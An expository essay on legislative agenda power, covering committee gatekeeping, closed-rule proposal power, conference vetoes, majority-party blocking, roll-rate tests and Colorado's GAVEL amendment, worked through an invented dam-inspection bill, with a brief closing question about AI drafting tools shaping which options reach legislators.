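# Legislative Gatekeepers and AI-Drafted Law: Agenda Power and Its Checks

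## How a proposal reaches a vote, and who can stop it

Agenda power is influence over which proposals a legislature votes on, rather than over how its members vote. Committee chairs and party leaders hold much of it, as do government ministers in many countries. It is harder to observe than voting because a bill that nobody schedules leaves no voting record.

When a bill fails to pass the US House of Representatives, it is almost always because it never came up for a vote. House members introduced 10,191 bills from January 2025 to August 2026, according to the sum of official tallies in the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), for 2025, and *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), for January to August 2026. The House passed 666 of these bills, roughly one in fifteen. It held 645 roll-call votes on all questions over the same period, so the great majority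 of the other 9,500 bills cannot have lost one.

Many of those bills had no chance anyway. Members introduce some to make a point, others may nearly duplicate one another, and leaders fold some into larger bills. So the totals show how few bills get through, but not how many of the rest a majority would have passed.

### One bill through the House

In an invented example, federal law requires owners of private dams to inspect them twice every ten years, and a representative whose district lies below an old dam wants five inspections instead. Ideas like this come from constituents, agencies, lobby groups and sometimes the President, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The representative is therefore the first person who can stop the proposal, by losing interest, and no record will show it.

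Next, someone has to turn the idea into legal text, which means deciding what counts as a dam, who counts as its owner, and what happens to an owner who skips an inspection. Members usually take this work to the House's legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who draft bills and amendments, but no House rule requires them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's short guide *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). By statute, the lawyers serve committees before individual members, so a lone representative's dam bill may have to wait. The public can't see this delay because the office works in confidence, but the representative can always have the bill drafted elsewhere.

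No one can block a bill at introduction. A representative submits it electronically or drops it into a wooden box on the House floor, and it receives a number. The Speaker, who presides over the House, then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over its contents, on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian.

The bill's first serious obstacle is the committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get attention. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) calls the chair the committee's chief agenda-setter. If the chair does nothing, the dam bill dies when the two-year Congress ends, without a vote or a stated reason. If the chair likes it, the committee may hold an optional hearing and then a markup, the meeting at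 which members vote on changes to the text. The chair also chooses which text the markup starts from, and may replace the representative's version with a new draft. A majority of the committee must then vote to report the bill, or recommend it to the full House. The committee could vote the bill down at this point, but committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win.

A reported bill goes onto a calendar, which is only a list of bills the House could take up. At the end of August 2026, 160 measures sat on the House's calendars. Majority party leaders decide which of them move, and they can stop a bill by leaving it there. A bill can also reach the floor without a committee reporting it. In 2025 the House passed 375 of its own bills although committees had reported only 368, so at least a few skipped that step.

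Leaders who want the dam bill to move have two main ways to bring it up. Most bills come up under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority for passage. A bill that might not get two-thirds needs a special rule, a resolution written by the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate for that bill. Nine of the committee's thirteen members come from the majority party, and the committee generally does what that party's leaders want. If it declines to write a rule for the dam bill, the bill stays on the calendar, again without anyone having to vote against it.

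The terms matter as much as the permission. The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* describes a range:

- Under an open rule, members may offer any amendment that complies with the House's standing rules.
- A modified-open rule adds a limit, such as a total time for amendments or a requirement to print them in advance.
- A structured rule permits only the amendments that it lists.
- Under a closed rule, members can in effect only accept or reject the bill, apart from any amendments that come from the committee that reported it.

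Special rules today are typically structured or closed. A special rule can also replace the bill's text when the House adopts the rule.

The House must adopt the special rule before it can consider the bill, and this is the first point at which the full House can vote to stop it. Members usually vote with their party, though the result can be close. Roll Call's *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by* (2026) reported that on September 1, 2026, five Republicans voted against their leaders' rule for measures on mining, whales and socialism, and two Democrats helped pass it.

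The House then debates the bill, considers any amendments that the special rule allows, usually takes up a last motion by the minority to send the bill back to committee, and votes on passage. It settles some questions by voice, but for many it uses an electronic system that records each member's vote. By this stage, stopping the dam bill takes a majority, often in a recorded vote.

The Senate then has to pass the same text. Its leaders have weaker tools than House leaders for bringing bills up. Most questions in the Senate have no time limit on debate, so opponents can hold a bill off unless three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, vote to end discussion. A senator can also tell the majority leader privately that he or she would object to taking up a bill, and the leader may then never try to bring it up.

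Some of these details may soon change. The House Rules Committee set aside September 2, 2026 to hear members' proposals for revising the House's rules for the Congress that begins in January 2027 (*Hearing Announcement*, 2026).

### Agenda power, persuasion and the veto

Every member of the House can vote against the dam bill, but only a few can keep it from coming to a vote. In *La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, the Spanish version of a handbook chapter, the political scientist Gary Cox (2008) uses the term "agenda power" only for special abilities to determine which bills a chamber considers and under what procedures. Voting no doesn't count as agenda power because every member can do it.

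Cox also explains why legislatures, whose members have equal votes, tolerate such unequal power over the agenda. In an assembly with no committees and no limits on speaking, every bill would need some of the limited floor time, and any member could talk a bill to death, so nothing would pass without near-unanimous consent. Busy legislatures avoid this by curbing the ordinary member's power to delay and giving a few offices privileged access to floor time. On this account, somebody has to choose among the bills, and the open questions are who does it and what restrains them.

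Negative agenda power is the ability to keep a proposal from being voted on. *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins's 2005 book on how majority parties control the House, lists the main forms it takes there: a chair can refuse to schedule hearings, a committee can vote not to report a bill, the Rules Committee can withhold a special rule, and the Speaker can delay. Only the committee's refusal to report involves a vote. A majority of the House can in principle reverse any of these decisions, for instance through a discharge petition, a motion signed by 218 members to take a bill away from a committee. Cox and McCubbins assume that such appeals usually take too much time and effort to succeed. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and much of their argument depends on it.

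Negative agenda power at one stage that a proposal must pass through, such as a committee, is usually called gatekeeping.

Proposal power, or positive agenda power, is the ability to decide the content of what comes to a vote. Cox defines positive agenda power slightly differently, as the ability to speed a bill to the floor or guarantee it a place there. These abilities often go together, because a person who can guarantee a vote usually has a say in the text. The committee chair in the dam example has some power both to block and to propose, since the chair can ignore the bill or substitute another draft for the markup. Legislatures face a trade-off in handing out these powers. Little passes when many people can block bills, but letting many people force their own proposals onto the floor burdens everyone else with bills they never agreed to.

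Agenda power differs from persuasion. A lobbyist who talks a member into supporting the dam bill, or a party whip who threatens one into opposing it, changes how that member votes on a question already in front of them. Agenda power works even if nobody changes their mind. Cox and McCubbins argue that American parties "specialize in controlling the agenda, rather than in controlling votes", though they add that leaders do seek a few extra votes when the count is close.

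An executive veto also differs from gatekeeping, although both can kill a bill. The President acts only after both chambers have passed an identical text, and has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or send it back. A veto is public, and two-thirds of each chamber can override it. (If Congress has adjourned, the President can sometimes kill a bill by leaving it unsigned, which is closer to what a chair does.) Overrides are rare, and by the end of August 2026 Congress had overridden neither of the President's two vetoes from 2025. Members therefore often adjust a bill early to suit the President, but the President can't stop them from voting on it.

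### A scale with five members

Political scientists often reduce a dispute like the one over dams to a single line, with each member's preferred policy as a point on it. Here the line shows the number of inspections every ten years. The status quo, the law that stays in force if no new bill passes, is 2. To simplify, we reduce the House to five members, whose ideal numbers are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and assume that each votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal.

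| Member | Ideal number | Choice between 2 and 5 | Choice between 2 and 7 | Choice between 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Winner | | 5, by 3 to 2 | 7, by 3 to 2 | 5, by 3 to 2 |

C is the median legislator, the member with equal numbers on either side. No proposal beats C's ideal of 5 in a majority vote, because A, B and C prefer 5 to anything higher, and C, D and E prefer it to anything lower. If the five could vote on every option, they would end up at 5.

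Suppose E writes a bill that asks for 7 and brings it up under a closed rule, which bans amendments. C would rather have 5 but must choose between 7 and 2, and 7 is closer, so the bill passes at 7. Under an open rule, C could offer an amendment to 5 and win. E gains by combining the power to propose with the ban on amendments, without changing anyone's mind about dams.

Or say that A chairs the committee. A wants fewer inspections and knows that the members would choose 5 if they could, so A never schedules the bill and the number stays at 2. Gatekeeping lets A protect the status quo, but not lower the number to 1.

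Real disputes rarely fit on one line. A dam bill might also settle who pays for the inspections, and when members care about both questions, there may be no option that beats all the others, so the order of voting matters more. Cox and McCubbins handle this by modeling many separate issues, each with its own scale, status quo and median. In their model, a party can shape the law a great deal by keeping some issues off the floor, even if every bill that reaches the floor ends at the median.

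### Where the government sets the timetable

In many parliamentary systems the executive controls the agenda directly. The British House of Commons is a strong example because its Standing Order 14 gives government business precedence at every sitting, with listed exceptions. Lilly's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?*, written for the Institute for Government during the Brexit votes, lists 13 Fridays in a session for bills from individual members, 20 days for opposition parties and 35 for topics that a committee of backbenchers chooses. The order, as published by the UK Parliament, puts at least 27 of those 35 days in the main chamber. But the government picks the dates for the opposition and backbench days, and can postpone a debate that might embarrass it.

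A British backbencher with the dam bill would compete for one of the 13 Fridays. Lilly cites an estimate that about 5% of the bills individual members introduced over the previous decade became law. In 2010 the Commons endorsed a plan for a cross-party committee to draft the weekly agenda, which members could then approve or reject. The government dropped the plan in 2013, saying it could find no consensus on how the system would work.

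### Before the first gate

Somebody has usually drafted a proposal before a chair, a Speaker or a minister decides what to do with it. Legislators and their staff have begun to give some of this work to AI drafters, which are AI systems that legislators, staff, agencies or outside groups use to write or revise legal text.

Suppose a representative's aide asks an AI system for a dam safety bill and gets back a competent draft that requires five inspections by the owner. State inspectors could do the inspections instead and charge the owner, but the draft doesn't include that option and the aide doesn't think to ask for it. The House may then debate how many inspections to require rather than who should do them. Does the system hold a power like a committee chair's, and if so, could the procedures that legislatures use to restrain chairs and party leaders also restrain it?

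## What a committee gains by not reporting a bill

In the five-member House described above, A kept the number of dam inspections at 2 by never scheduling the bill. A had reason to refuse only because the other members would have rewritten the bill. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay set out the general argument in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983), and much of the later debate about committees starts from it.

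### When blocking pays

Suppose the House is deciding who pays for dam inspections rather than how often to inspect them. The scale is now the percentage of the cost that a dam's owner pays, from 0 to 100. The median legislator wants 50. The committee with jurisdiction, which the model treats as one person, wants 70. As before, everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The House considers bills under an open rule.

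Under these conditions the committee can't get 70. If it reports a bill at 70, another member offers an amendment to 50, and the amendment wins. The same happens to a bill at 60 or 51, so the committee can only choose between the status quo and 50.

Since 50 is 20 points from the committee's ideal, the committee prefers any status quo closer than that. It therefore blocks a bill when the status quo is between 50 and 90.

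If owners pay 75 percent today, the committee is only 5 points from its ideal of 70. Members would amend any bill it reported to 50, which is 20 points from that ideal, so the committee doesn't report one, even though a majority would vote for the cut. If owners pay 95 percent, the committee is 25 points from its ideal. It then reports a bill, knowing that members will amend it to 50, because 50 is still closer to what it wants. It also reports a bill when owners pay less than 50 percent, since both the committee and the median legislator then want them to pay more.

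In general, if the median legislator's ideal is *m* and the committee's is a higher number *c*, the committee blocks when the status quo lies between *m* and 2*c* − *m*. That range is twice as wide as the distance between the committee and the median, so gatekeeping matters more the further apart they are. With the median at 50, a committee at 60 would block only when the status quo lies between 50 and 70, and a committee at 50 would never block anything that a majority wanted to pass.

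The committee may gain little by blocking compared with what others lose. If the status quo is 89, blocking the bill leaves the committee only one point better off than a law at 50 would, but it leaves the median legislator 39 points from their ideal.

All this assumes that the committee foresees the amendments. Suppose instead that it just reports the bill it likes best. With a status quo of 75, it reports a bill at 70, hoping to gain 5 points. Members amend the bill to 50, and the committee ends up 20 points from its ideal instead of 5. With a status quo of 95, the mistake does the committee no harm, because a far-sighted committee would have reported a bill too. Lack of foresight hurts the committee only at status quos where it should have blocked, and the median legislator gains in those cases.

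A committee has more trouble foreseeing how a bill will be amended when the bill covers more than one issue. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) work through a case with three members and two issues, in which one member stands in for the committee. Some amendment can win against almost any bill this member reports. Some of the amended versions are better for the committee than the status quo and others are worse, and the committee cannot control which one wins. A cautious committee might therefore hold back even a bill that would probably have turned out well.

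### The power to make the only offer

The committee's problem so far has been the open rule. Under a closed rule nobody can offer 50, and the committee becomes much stronger.

The standard model of this situation comes from local budgets rather than Congress. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget voters will approve. The official makes one proposal. If a majority rejects it, spending goes to a fallback level, which the law sets and the official can't change.

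The same reasoning applies to the dam committee. Suppose owners now pay 40 percent and the median legislator's ideal is 50. The median legislator will accept anything up to 60, which is as far from 50 as the current 40 is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The committee would like 70 but knows that 70 would lose, so it proposes 60, which passes.

If owners currently pay only 20 percent, the status quo is 30 points below the median legislator's ideal, so the median legislator would accept anything up to 80. The committee proposes 70, its own ideal, and the bill passes. For any status quo below 50, the committee gets 100 minus the status quo or 70, whichever is lower.

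A bad status quo strengthens the committee because the median legislator must live with it if the bill fails. Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." Voting no leaves the median legislator with a slightly wrong law if owners currently pay 40 percent, but a badly wrong one if they pay 20 percent.

| Owners' share under the status quo | Result under an open rule | Result under a closed rule |
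|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 (committee blocks) | 60 (no bill suits both sides) |
| 75 | 75 (committee blocks) | 70 |
| 95 | 50 | 70 |

The committee does at least as well under the closed rule in every row. It can report a bill without risking a worse outcome, since nobody can amend it.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that must destroy an old bridge to replace it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if the new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. But if the department makes voters a single offer, it can get more money when the old bridge is in worse condition.

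They also saw a way to test the theory in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit. The limit was based on a 1916 figure, increased by 6 percent a year, so some districts had a comfortable amount to fall back on if voters said no, while many others had little or nothing. If school boards used their control of the proposal, districts with a low limit should have spent more, other things equal, but if competing proposals constrained the boards, the limit shouldn't have mattered. The 1978 article described this test but did not yet have results.

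To control budgets, some reformers wanted Congress to review programs every five years as if each one were starting from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could help agencies whose programs most members wanted to keep, because an agency that controls the proposal can ask for more money when the alternative is no funding.

Real House committees fall between the two columns of the table because they need party leaders' help to limit amendments. Shepsle and Weingast wrote in 1987 that legislatures rarely prohibit all changes to committee bills, so they called committee power "essentially negative". Most special rules in the House now limit amendments, so a committee on good terms with party leaders may have less to fear from reporting a bill than it did then.

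### Does the committee get a second chance?

A majority that wants 50 doesn't have to accept 75, since it can use a discharge petition. Majorities have long had such ways around committees but have seldom used them, and Shepsle and Weingast set out to explain why. They point out that the foundations of committee power are nowhere "carved in granite".

The usual explanation for deference to committees was that members defer to one another's because they want the same treatment for their own. Shepsle and Weingast find this too vague, since members often have good reasons to break such a bargain and little stops them. Punishment works in some cases. When Senator James Buckley of New York tried to shrink a large bill for river and harbor projects, the only cut that resulted was to a project in New York. But a committee can punish members this way only if its bills matter to many of them, divide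 easily by district, and come up regularly, and many committees don't handle such bills.

Their own answer is that committees get a second chance at a bill after the floor has voted on it, which they call an "ex post veto". Suppose that owners now pay 75 percent and the committee reports a bill at 70. A member offers an amendment to 50. The median legislator likes 50 best, but knows that if the amendment passes, the committee will kill the bill later and owners will keep paying 75. The median legislator prefers 70 to 75 and so votes against the amendment, which an observer might mistake for deference to the committee.

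The late veto has limits. If a member offers an amendment to 66, the committee has no reason to carry out its threat, because 66 is closer to 70 than 75 is. The amendment therefore passes, and the law ends up at about 65, where the committee no longer cares whether the bill survives.

If owners pay 60 percent instead, no change suits both sides, so forcing the bill out of committee achieves nothing. Members can discharge it and amend it to 50 percent, but the committee will kill it at the end. Shepsle and Weingast give this as the reason that bills that reached 218 signatures on a discharge petition almost never became law.

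They locate the veto in the conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that settles differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. The presiding officers appoint its members, called conferees, mostly on the advice of the chairs whose committees handled the bill. A majority of each chamber's conferees must sign any agreement. They counted roughly 2,570 conferees from 1981 to 1983, leaving out several omnibus budget bills, and found that only 14 came from outside the committee with jurisdiction. As many as three-quarters of new laws passed without a conference, but nearly all the major ones went through one.

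Besides blocking a bill, conferees with some freedom over the text could make the kind of take-it-or-leave-it offer that Romer and Rosenthal describe, because each chamber had to vote on the conference agreement without amending it. This would give a committee proposal power at the last stage even if the House had debated its bill under an open rule.

The theory also implies that policy can change when a committee's membership does, even if the rest of the chamber stays the same. Shepsle and Weingast cite earlier work by Weingast and Mark Moran on the Federal Trade Commission, which changed direction in the 1970s after heavy turnover on its Senate oversight committee.

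Keith Krehbiel disagreed later that year in the same journal. In Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast (1987), *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?*, he argues that no congressional committee has ever had a late veto that the chamber couldn't get around, and that committees are tightly constrained by the members they report to. Shepsle and Weingast defend their model in reply.

Krehbiel's point about the rules is hard to dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Legislative Differences in Congress*, the chambers can skip a conference and send amendments back and forth until they agree. The House often does this under a special rule, which gives party leaders more influence over the choice than the committee has. A 1974 House rule also limited the Speaker's choice of conferees by requiring that most of them be members who, in the Speaker's judgment, had generally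 supported the House's position.

*An Examination of Strategic Opportunities Provided by the Conference Committee Procedure* (Nagler 1989) tested the theory on spending bills from 1973 to 1980. Nagler used roll-call votes to estimate how much each legislator wanted to spend, and compared the appropriations committees' preferences with those of their chambers. If committees had a late veto, the chambers should sometimes have given way to them. He found that conferences didn't produce deference to the committees, and there seemed to be no deference at all.

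This counts against Shepsle and Weingast, but it covers only one unusual pair of committees. Congress has to fund the government every year, so killing a spending bill is a poor threat. A committee that handles dams can let a bill die without causing a government shutdown.

Conferences may have given committees power in the 1980s, but they can't explain much committee power now, because Congress has almost stopped holding them. There were 66 conference reports in 1995–96 and three in 2019–20, according to Roll Call's *Conference calls a rare occurrence* (2022). Committee chairs may still join private talks over a final text, but this gives them influence, not a veto.

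### Why would a majority put up with it?

Krehbiel later returned to the question in *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005), which shows that giving a committee a gatekeeping right is inferior to giving it an ordinary veto. Under the gatekeeping right, as in Denzau and Mackay's model, the committee can keep the status quo by refusing to let anyone act. Under an ordinary veto, the committee can reject a bill after the other legislators have settled on it.

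The dam example shows why. With a status quo of 75, a gatekeeping committee blocks the bill and the law stays at 75. A committee with a veto can let the House work on the bill, because it can still reject the result. The House then passes the version it likes best among those that will survive, which here is 65. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) describes the same behavior in a legislature that expects a president's veto. The committee is 5 points from its ideal either way, so it loses nothing, while the median legislator is 15 points away instead of 25.

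With a status quo of 89, the law moves to 51 under the veto. When the status quo is between 50 and 70, or when the committee would have reported a bill anyway, the two rights lead to the same result. So neither the committee nor the median legislator ever does worse under the veto, and the median legislator sometimes does far better. Oddly, the committee Shepsle and Weingast describe, which can also veto a bill at the end, would therefore do the majority less harm than one that can only refuse to report a bill.

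A majority that writes its own rules has little reason to grant a pure gatekeeping right. Crombez and colleagues surveyed governmental institutions and found that such written rights are rare or nonexistent, although political scientists routinely include them in their models. In the US House, for example, the rules let a majority overrule a chair.

Committees may still have power, because overruling one may be too much trouble, as Cox and McCubbins assume. They compare the idea that a majority can always extract a bill to the Coase theorem, a result in economics about what people would agree to if bargaining took no effort. The disagreement is about how hard it is to go around a committee. The simplest models can't settle it, because in them, overruling a committee is either effortless or impossible.

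A majority may also benefit from letting a committee have its way. Thomas Gilligan and Krehbiel argue in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987) that the majority gives up some control in return for expertise. Members often don't know what a law will do. A committee can find out, but this takes time, and the committee has less reason to do the work if the House will rewrite its bill anyway.

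In a simplified version, suppose the House doesn't know how states will charge for inspections, so a law that sets the owners' share at 50 percent is equally likely to leave them paying 40 or 60 percent. If nobody studies the question, the outcome will be 10 points from the median legislator's ideal of 50. Suppose the committee's ideal is 57 this time. Without a study, the outcome would be either 17 or 3 points from that ideal, an average of 10.

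Under an open rule, the committee could study the question and report what it found, and the House would then adjust the law so that owners actually paid 50. The committee would be 7 points from its ideal instead of 10, a gain of only 3. Under a closed rule, it could write a bill that made owners actually pay 57, for a gain of 10. If the effort of the study outweighs any gain smaller than 5 points, the committee will do the study only under a closed rule.

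The median legislator should then want the closed rule too, as long as the status quo is bad enough to make the committee's bill worth passing. A law that reliably produces 57 is 7 points off, which is better than being 10 points off through ignorance. But the bargain fails for the committee that wants 70, because its bill would leave the median legislator 20 points away, and the House would do better to legislate uninformed.

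In Denzau and Mackay's theory, blocking matters most when a committee is far from the median, while in the informational theory, a well-informed majority has most reason to defer to a committee close to the median. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument is mainly about limits on amendments, but similar reasoning can cover blocking. A majority that wants careful work might let committees block some bills, and make it difficult but not impossible to take a bill away from a committee whose advice it no longer trusts.

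### Looking for bills that never got a vote

These theories are hard to test because successful blocking leaves little evidence. In the first dam example, a researcher who studied only floor votes would see the bills that replaced a status quo of 40 or 95. In both cases the law moved to 50, so the committee would look as if it had no power. The researcher would see no vote on the status quo of 75, which the committee preserved by not reporting a bill.

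Counting a committee's victories on the floor doesn't solve the problem. Nagler reviews an early attempt by James Dyson and John Soule, who recorded how often the majority of a committee was on the winning side of roll calls from 1955 to 1964. Committees often won, but they may have reported only bills they expected to pass, or wanted the same things as other members.

Other researchers compared what committees and chambers wanted. Nagler describes a study in which Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers estimated the minimum wage each senator preferred and found no evidence that the committee influenced what the Senate did. But the study covered only one bill, which had already reached the floor.

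Starting from the bills that died is difficult for a different reason. Most of them would have died anyway, for lack of support or time, and the theory applies only to those that a majority would have passed if the committee had let it. A committee that gets hundreds of bills and has time for thirty must set most of them aside, even if it agrees with the median legislator about everything.

The number of new laws is no better as a measure, because it can fall sharply without committees blocking more bills than usual. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported that fewer bills became law in 2023–24 than in any Congress since at least the 1980s, and linked this to infighting among House Republicans and standoffs with a Democratic Senate and White House.

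To identify blocking, a researcher needs to know where the status quo stood on bills that never got a vote. Thieme (2021), in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, estimated this for Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin. These states record whether organizations support or oppose the bills they lobby on, including bills that never reach the floor. These positions can partly substitute for the missing votes. For example, if mostly left-leaning groups support a bill and mostly right-leaning groups oppose it, the law it would replace probably lies to its right. Thieme could therefore compare the status quo for bills that reached the floor with that for bills that didn't.

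The three states have five legislative chambers between them, since Nebraska has only one. Thieme found substantial evidence of gatekeeping and asked whether it followed party lines. In the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly, majority-party blocking explained the pattern better than a nonpartisan account did. In the other three chambers, Thieme couldn't tell from the data which explanation was better. Thieme also found that strong party institutions don't necessarily make gatekeeping mostly partisan.

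This is better evidence than floor votes because it includes the bills the theory is about. But it still doesn't isolate what committees do for themselves, since a chair in the US House may block a bill because either the committee or the majority party dislikes it. Much of the research since 2005 is about the second possibility. Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, list studies of it in both chambers of Congress and in state legislatures.

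## How a majority party keeps bills off the floor

Every House committee chair belongs to the majority party, whose leaders also control the floor schedule. A bill that most of the party dislikes can therefore die even if its committee has no objection. Cox and McCubbins base their account of American party government, called procedural cartel theory, on this kind of blocking. In this theory, the majority party takes nearly all the offices that control the agenda, much as firms in a cartel take control of a market, and uses them to keep bills that would split the party from reaching a vote.

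### Why members hand over the schedule

Voters judge House candidates partly by their party's record in Congress. If the majority fights with itself in public, even members who took no part may lose votes. Every member gains from the party's good reputation, but a member who can win support at home with a bill that splits the party has little reason to hold it back.

Cox and McCubbins compare the party to a law firm in which the senior partners, the Speaker and the committee chairs, look after the business. These leaders lose their offices if the party loses its majority, so they have a strong personal interest in its reputation. The other members let them decide what the House votes on, and in return expect them to stop bills that most of the party opposes. In this theory, a party's reputation depends on old laws as well as new ones, so the party can earn credit just by preventing the repeal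 of a law its voters value.

The Speaker, the Rules Committee or a committee chair can each hold up a bill alone, so blocking a bill takes less cooperation than passing one. Even a badly divided party can do it. Cox and McCubbins expect party members to hand out more power to delay bills when they disagree, and more power to advance bills when they agree.

John Aldrich and David Rohde are the main proponents of a rival theory, conditional party government. They argue that members give their leaders more power as the party becomes more united and more distant from its opponents. Cox and McCubbins accept a version of this for passing new laws, but they don't think the power to block bills depends on these conditions.

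*Final Passage Votes*, a chapter of the same book, examines the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law (Cox and McCubbins, 2005). In 2003 and 2004, under a Republican majority, the committee reported 64 bills, and Republicans had sponsored 61 of them. Two of the three Democratic bills passed the House. Both concerned relations with Burma, and they drew only two dissenting votes. The Republican bills included a bitterly disputed overhaul of employers' pension plans. The chair rewrote it, brought it up at an 11 p.m. meeting and told members to be ready to vote the next morning. The committee's figures don't show whether a majority of the House would have passed the Democratic bills that did not advance.

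### Which laws the party protects

The argument about blocking works like the committee model under an open rule, with the median member of the majority party in place of the committee. In the dam inspection example, suppose the median legislator still wants owners to pay 50 percent of the cost and the majority party's median member wants them to pay 60 percent.

Any bill that reaches the floor ends up at 50, which is 10 points from the party median's ideal. Most of the party therefore prefers to keep any status quo between 50 and 70, and party leaders never let the House reopen those laws.

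To see what this does to the voting record, we can add a minority party whose median member wants 30.

| Owners' share under the status quo | Most of the majority party prefers | Most of the minority party prefers | If every bill gets a vote | If the majority party can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 50 | 50 | Passes with both parties in favor | Same |
| 10 to 50 | 50 | Status quo | Passes against the minority party | Same |
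| 50 to 70 | Status quo | 50 | Passes against the majority party | No vote |
| Above 70 | 50 | 50 | Passes with both parties in favor | Same |

Blocking bills lets the party tilt the law as a whole in its direction, even though it gets nothing passed that the median legislator dislikes and no member has to vote against their own opinion. If there were ten such laws, with owners' shares of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, an unrestricted House would move them all to 50, raising five and lowering five. With blocking, it would raise the same five but lower only three, because the party would keep bills to change the laws at 55 and 65 off the floor.

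The theory is weakest at explaining why the majority party's moderates don't break with it more often. Suppose that owners now pay 65 percent and that the median legislator belongs to the majority party. That member is 15 points from their ideal and could get exactly what they want by joining the minority to force a vote, as some members of the majority have done in a recent run of discharge petitions. One reason moderates don't do this all the time is the effort it takes. Cox and McCubbins also argue that moderates benefit from the party's reputation. But they concede that the majority party has to win the key procedural votes, and that its leaders may need to influence members to do so. The theory therefore still depends on some party discipline, though it may be easier to enforce because few voters follow procedural votes.

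### Counting rolls

Cox and McCubbins test the theory by looking for bills that should never have reached the floor. A bill *rolls* a party when it passes even though most of the party's members vote against it. The party's *roll rate* is the share of final-passage votes on which this happens. If majority leaders block every bill that most of their party opposes, and make no mistakes, the majority's roll rate should be zero.

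The majority party in the House is almost never rolled, meaning that bills almost never pass when most of its members vote against them. Shor and Kistner (2023), in *Comparing Leviathans*, report that fewer than 0.5 percent of final-passage votes on bills in Congress rolled the majority party between 2013 and 2021. The House minority party, which can't keep bills off the floor, is rolled far more often.

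The gap between the parties' roll rates proves little about the theory by itself, as the ten dam laws show. If all ten come to a vote, two bills roll the majority party and four roll the minority. The minority's roll rate is then 40 percent and the majority's is 20 percent, even though neither party has any power over the agenda, because the median legislator is closer to the majority party. When the majority can block bills, its own rate falls to zero and the minority's rises to 50 percent, because the same four rolls now come out of only eight votes.

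The majority's low roll rate is also ambiguous. If no existing laws lay between 50 and 70, the majority would never be rolled, even if every bill got a vote. An earlier House with similar views might already have changed any laws in that range.

Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, generalizes this objection. He models a legislature whose members carry party labels but vote only on their own preferences, with some randomness. Roll rates in this legislature suggest party influence where there is none and make the majority party look especially powerful. Data from the House fit the nonpartisan model.

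Patterson and Schwartz (2020), in *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, worked out how to count all the possible rolls and concluded that the House majority's tiny roll rates are about what chance would produce, either alone or within some natural constraints. Leaders may still block bills, but we would see roughly the same low roll rate if they didn't.

A majority party can also be rolled while its leaders are still in control. *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* describes hypothetical and probable real cases in which the majority party causes its own roll because it gains from the result. For example, its members may want a bill to pass without wanting to vote for it, and the minority can supply the votes. Leaders can also decide that a bill matters more than party unity. In April 2024 the Republican Speaker chose to bring up military aid for Ukraine, and the House passed it by 311 to 112.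 The Republican majority was rolled, with 101 Republicans in favor and 112 against.

Senate leaders have no equivalent of the House Rules Committee and less control over amendments, yet Shor and Kistner cite two studies that found similarly low majority roll rates in the Senate. If the House's procedures kept its roll rate down, we might expect the Senate's to be higher. Senate leaders may have other ways to block bills, but the similarity makes it hard to attribute the House's low rate to any particular rule.

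### Colorado guarantees every bill a vote

A better test would change the leaders' powers without changing the legislators. Colorado came close to this in 1988, when voters added the GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") amendment to the state constitution. It guaranteed each bill a hearing and a vote in committee, and a floor vote if the committee approved it. A committee could still kill a bill, but only by voting to do so.

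In *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010), Cox, Kousser and McCubbins used this change, along with a similar comparison in California, to study votes with and without agenda control by the majority party while each state's membership stayed much the same. According to Shor and Kistner's summary of the study, the majority's roll rate was higher in both states under rules that guaranteed votes. If legislators' preferences explained everything, those rules should have made little difference to how often the majority lost.

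Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, a set of notes by political science graduate students, adds that the minority had fewer rolls when the majority lacked agenda control. In the dam example, too, the minority's roll rate is lower without blocking, at 40 percent compared with 50 percent.

According to the notes, the minority did badly and the majority did well under both sets of rules. Formal agenda powers therefore explain only part of the majority's advantage. The writer attributes much of the rest to leaders who persuade their members. A simpler possible explanation, based on Krehbiel's model, is that the majority party is usually closer to the median legislator and would win more often anyway.

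The direction in which bills moved policy may be better evidence than the number of rolls. According to Wikisum's notes on a 2005 conference version of the study, majorities let through far more bills that moved policy away from their side when they lacked agenda control. Colorado's Republicans let through more bills that moved it left, and California's Democrats more that moved it right. The differences in roll rates were weak, according to the notes, and this evidence was stronger. It also bears more directly on the theory, since a party that can block bills gives up fewer of the laws it likes.

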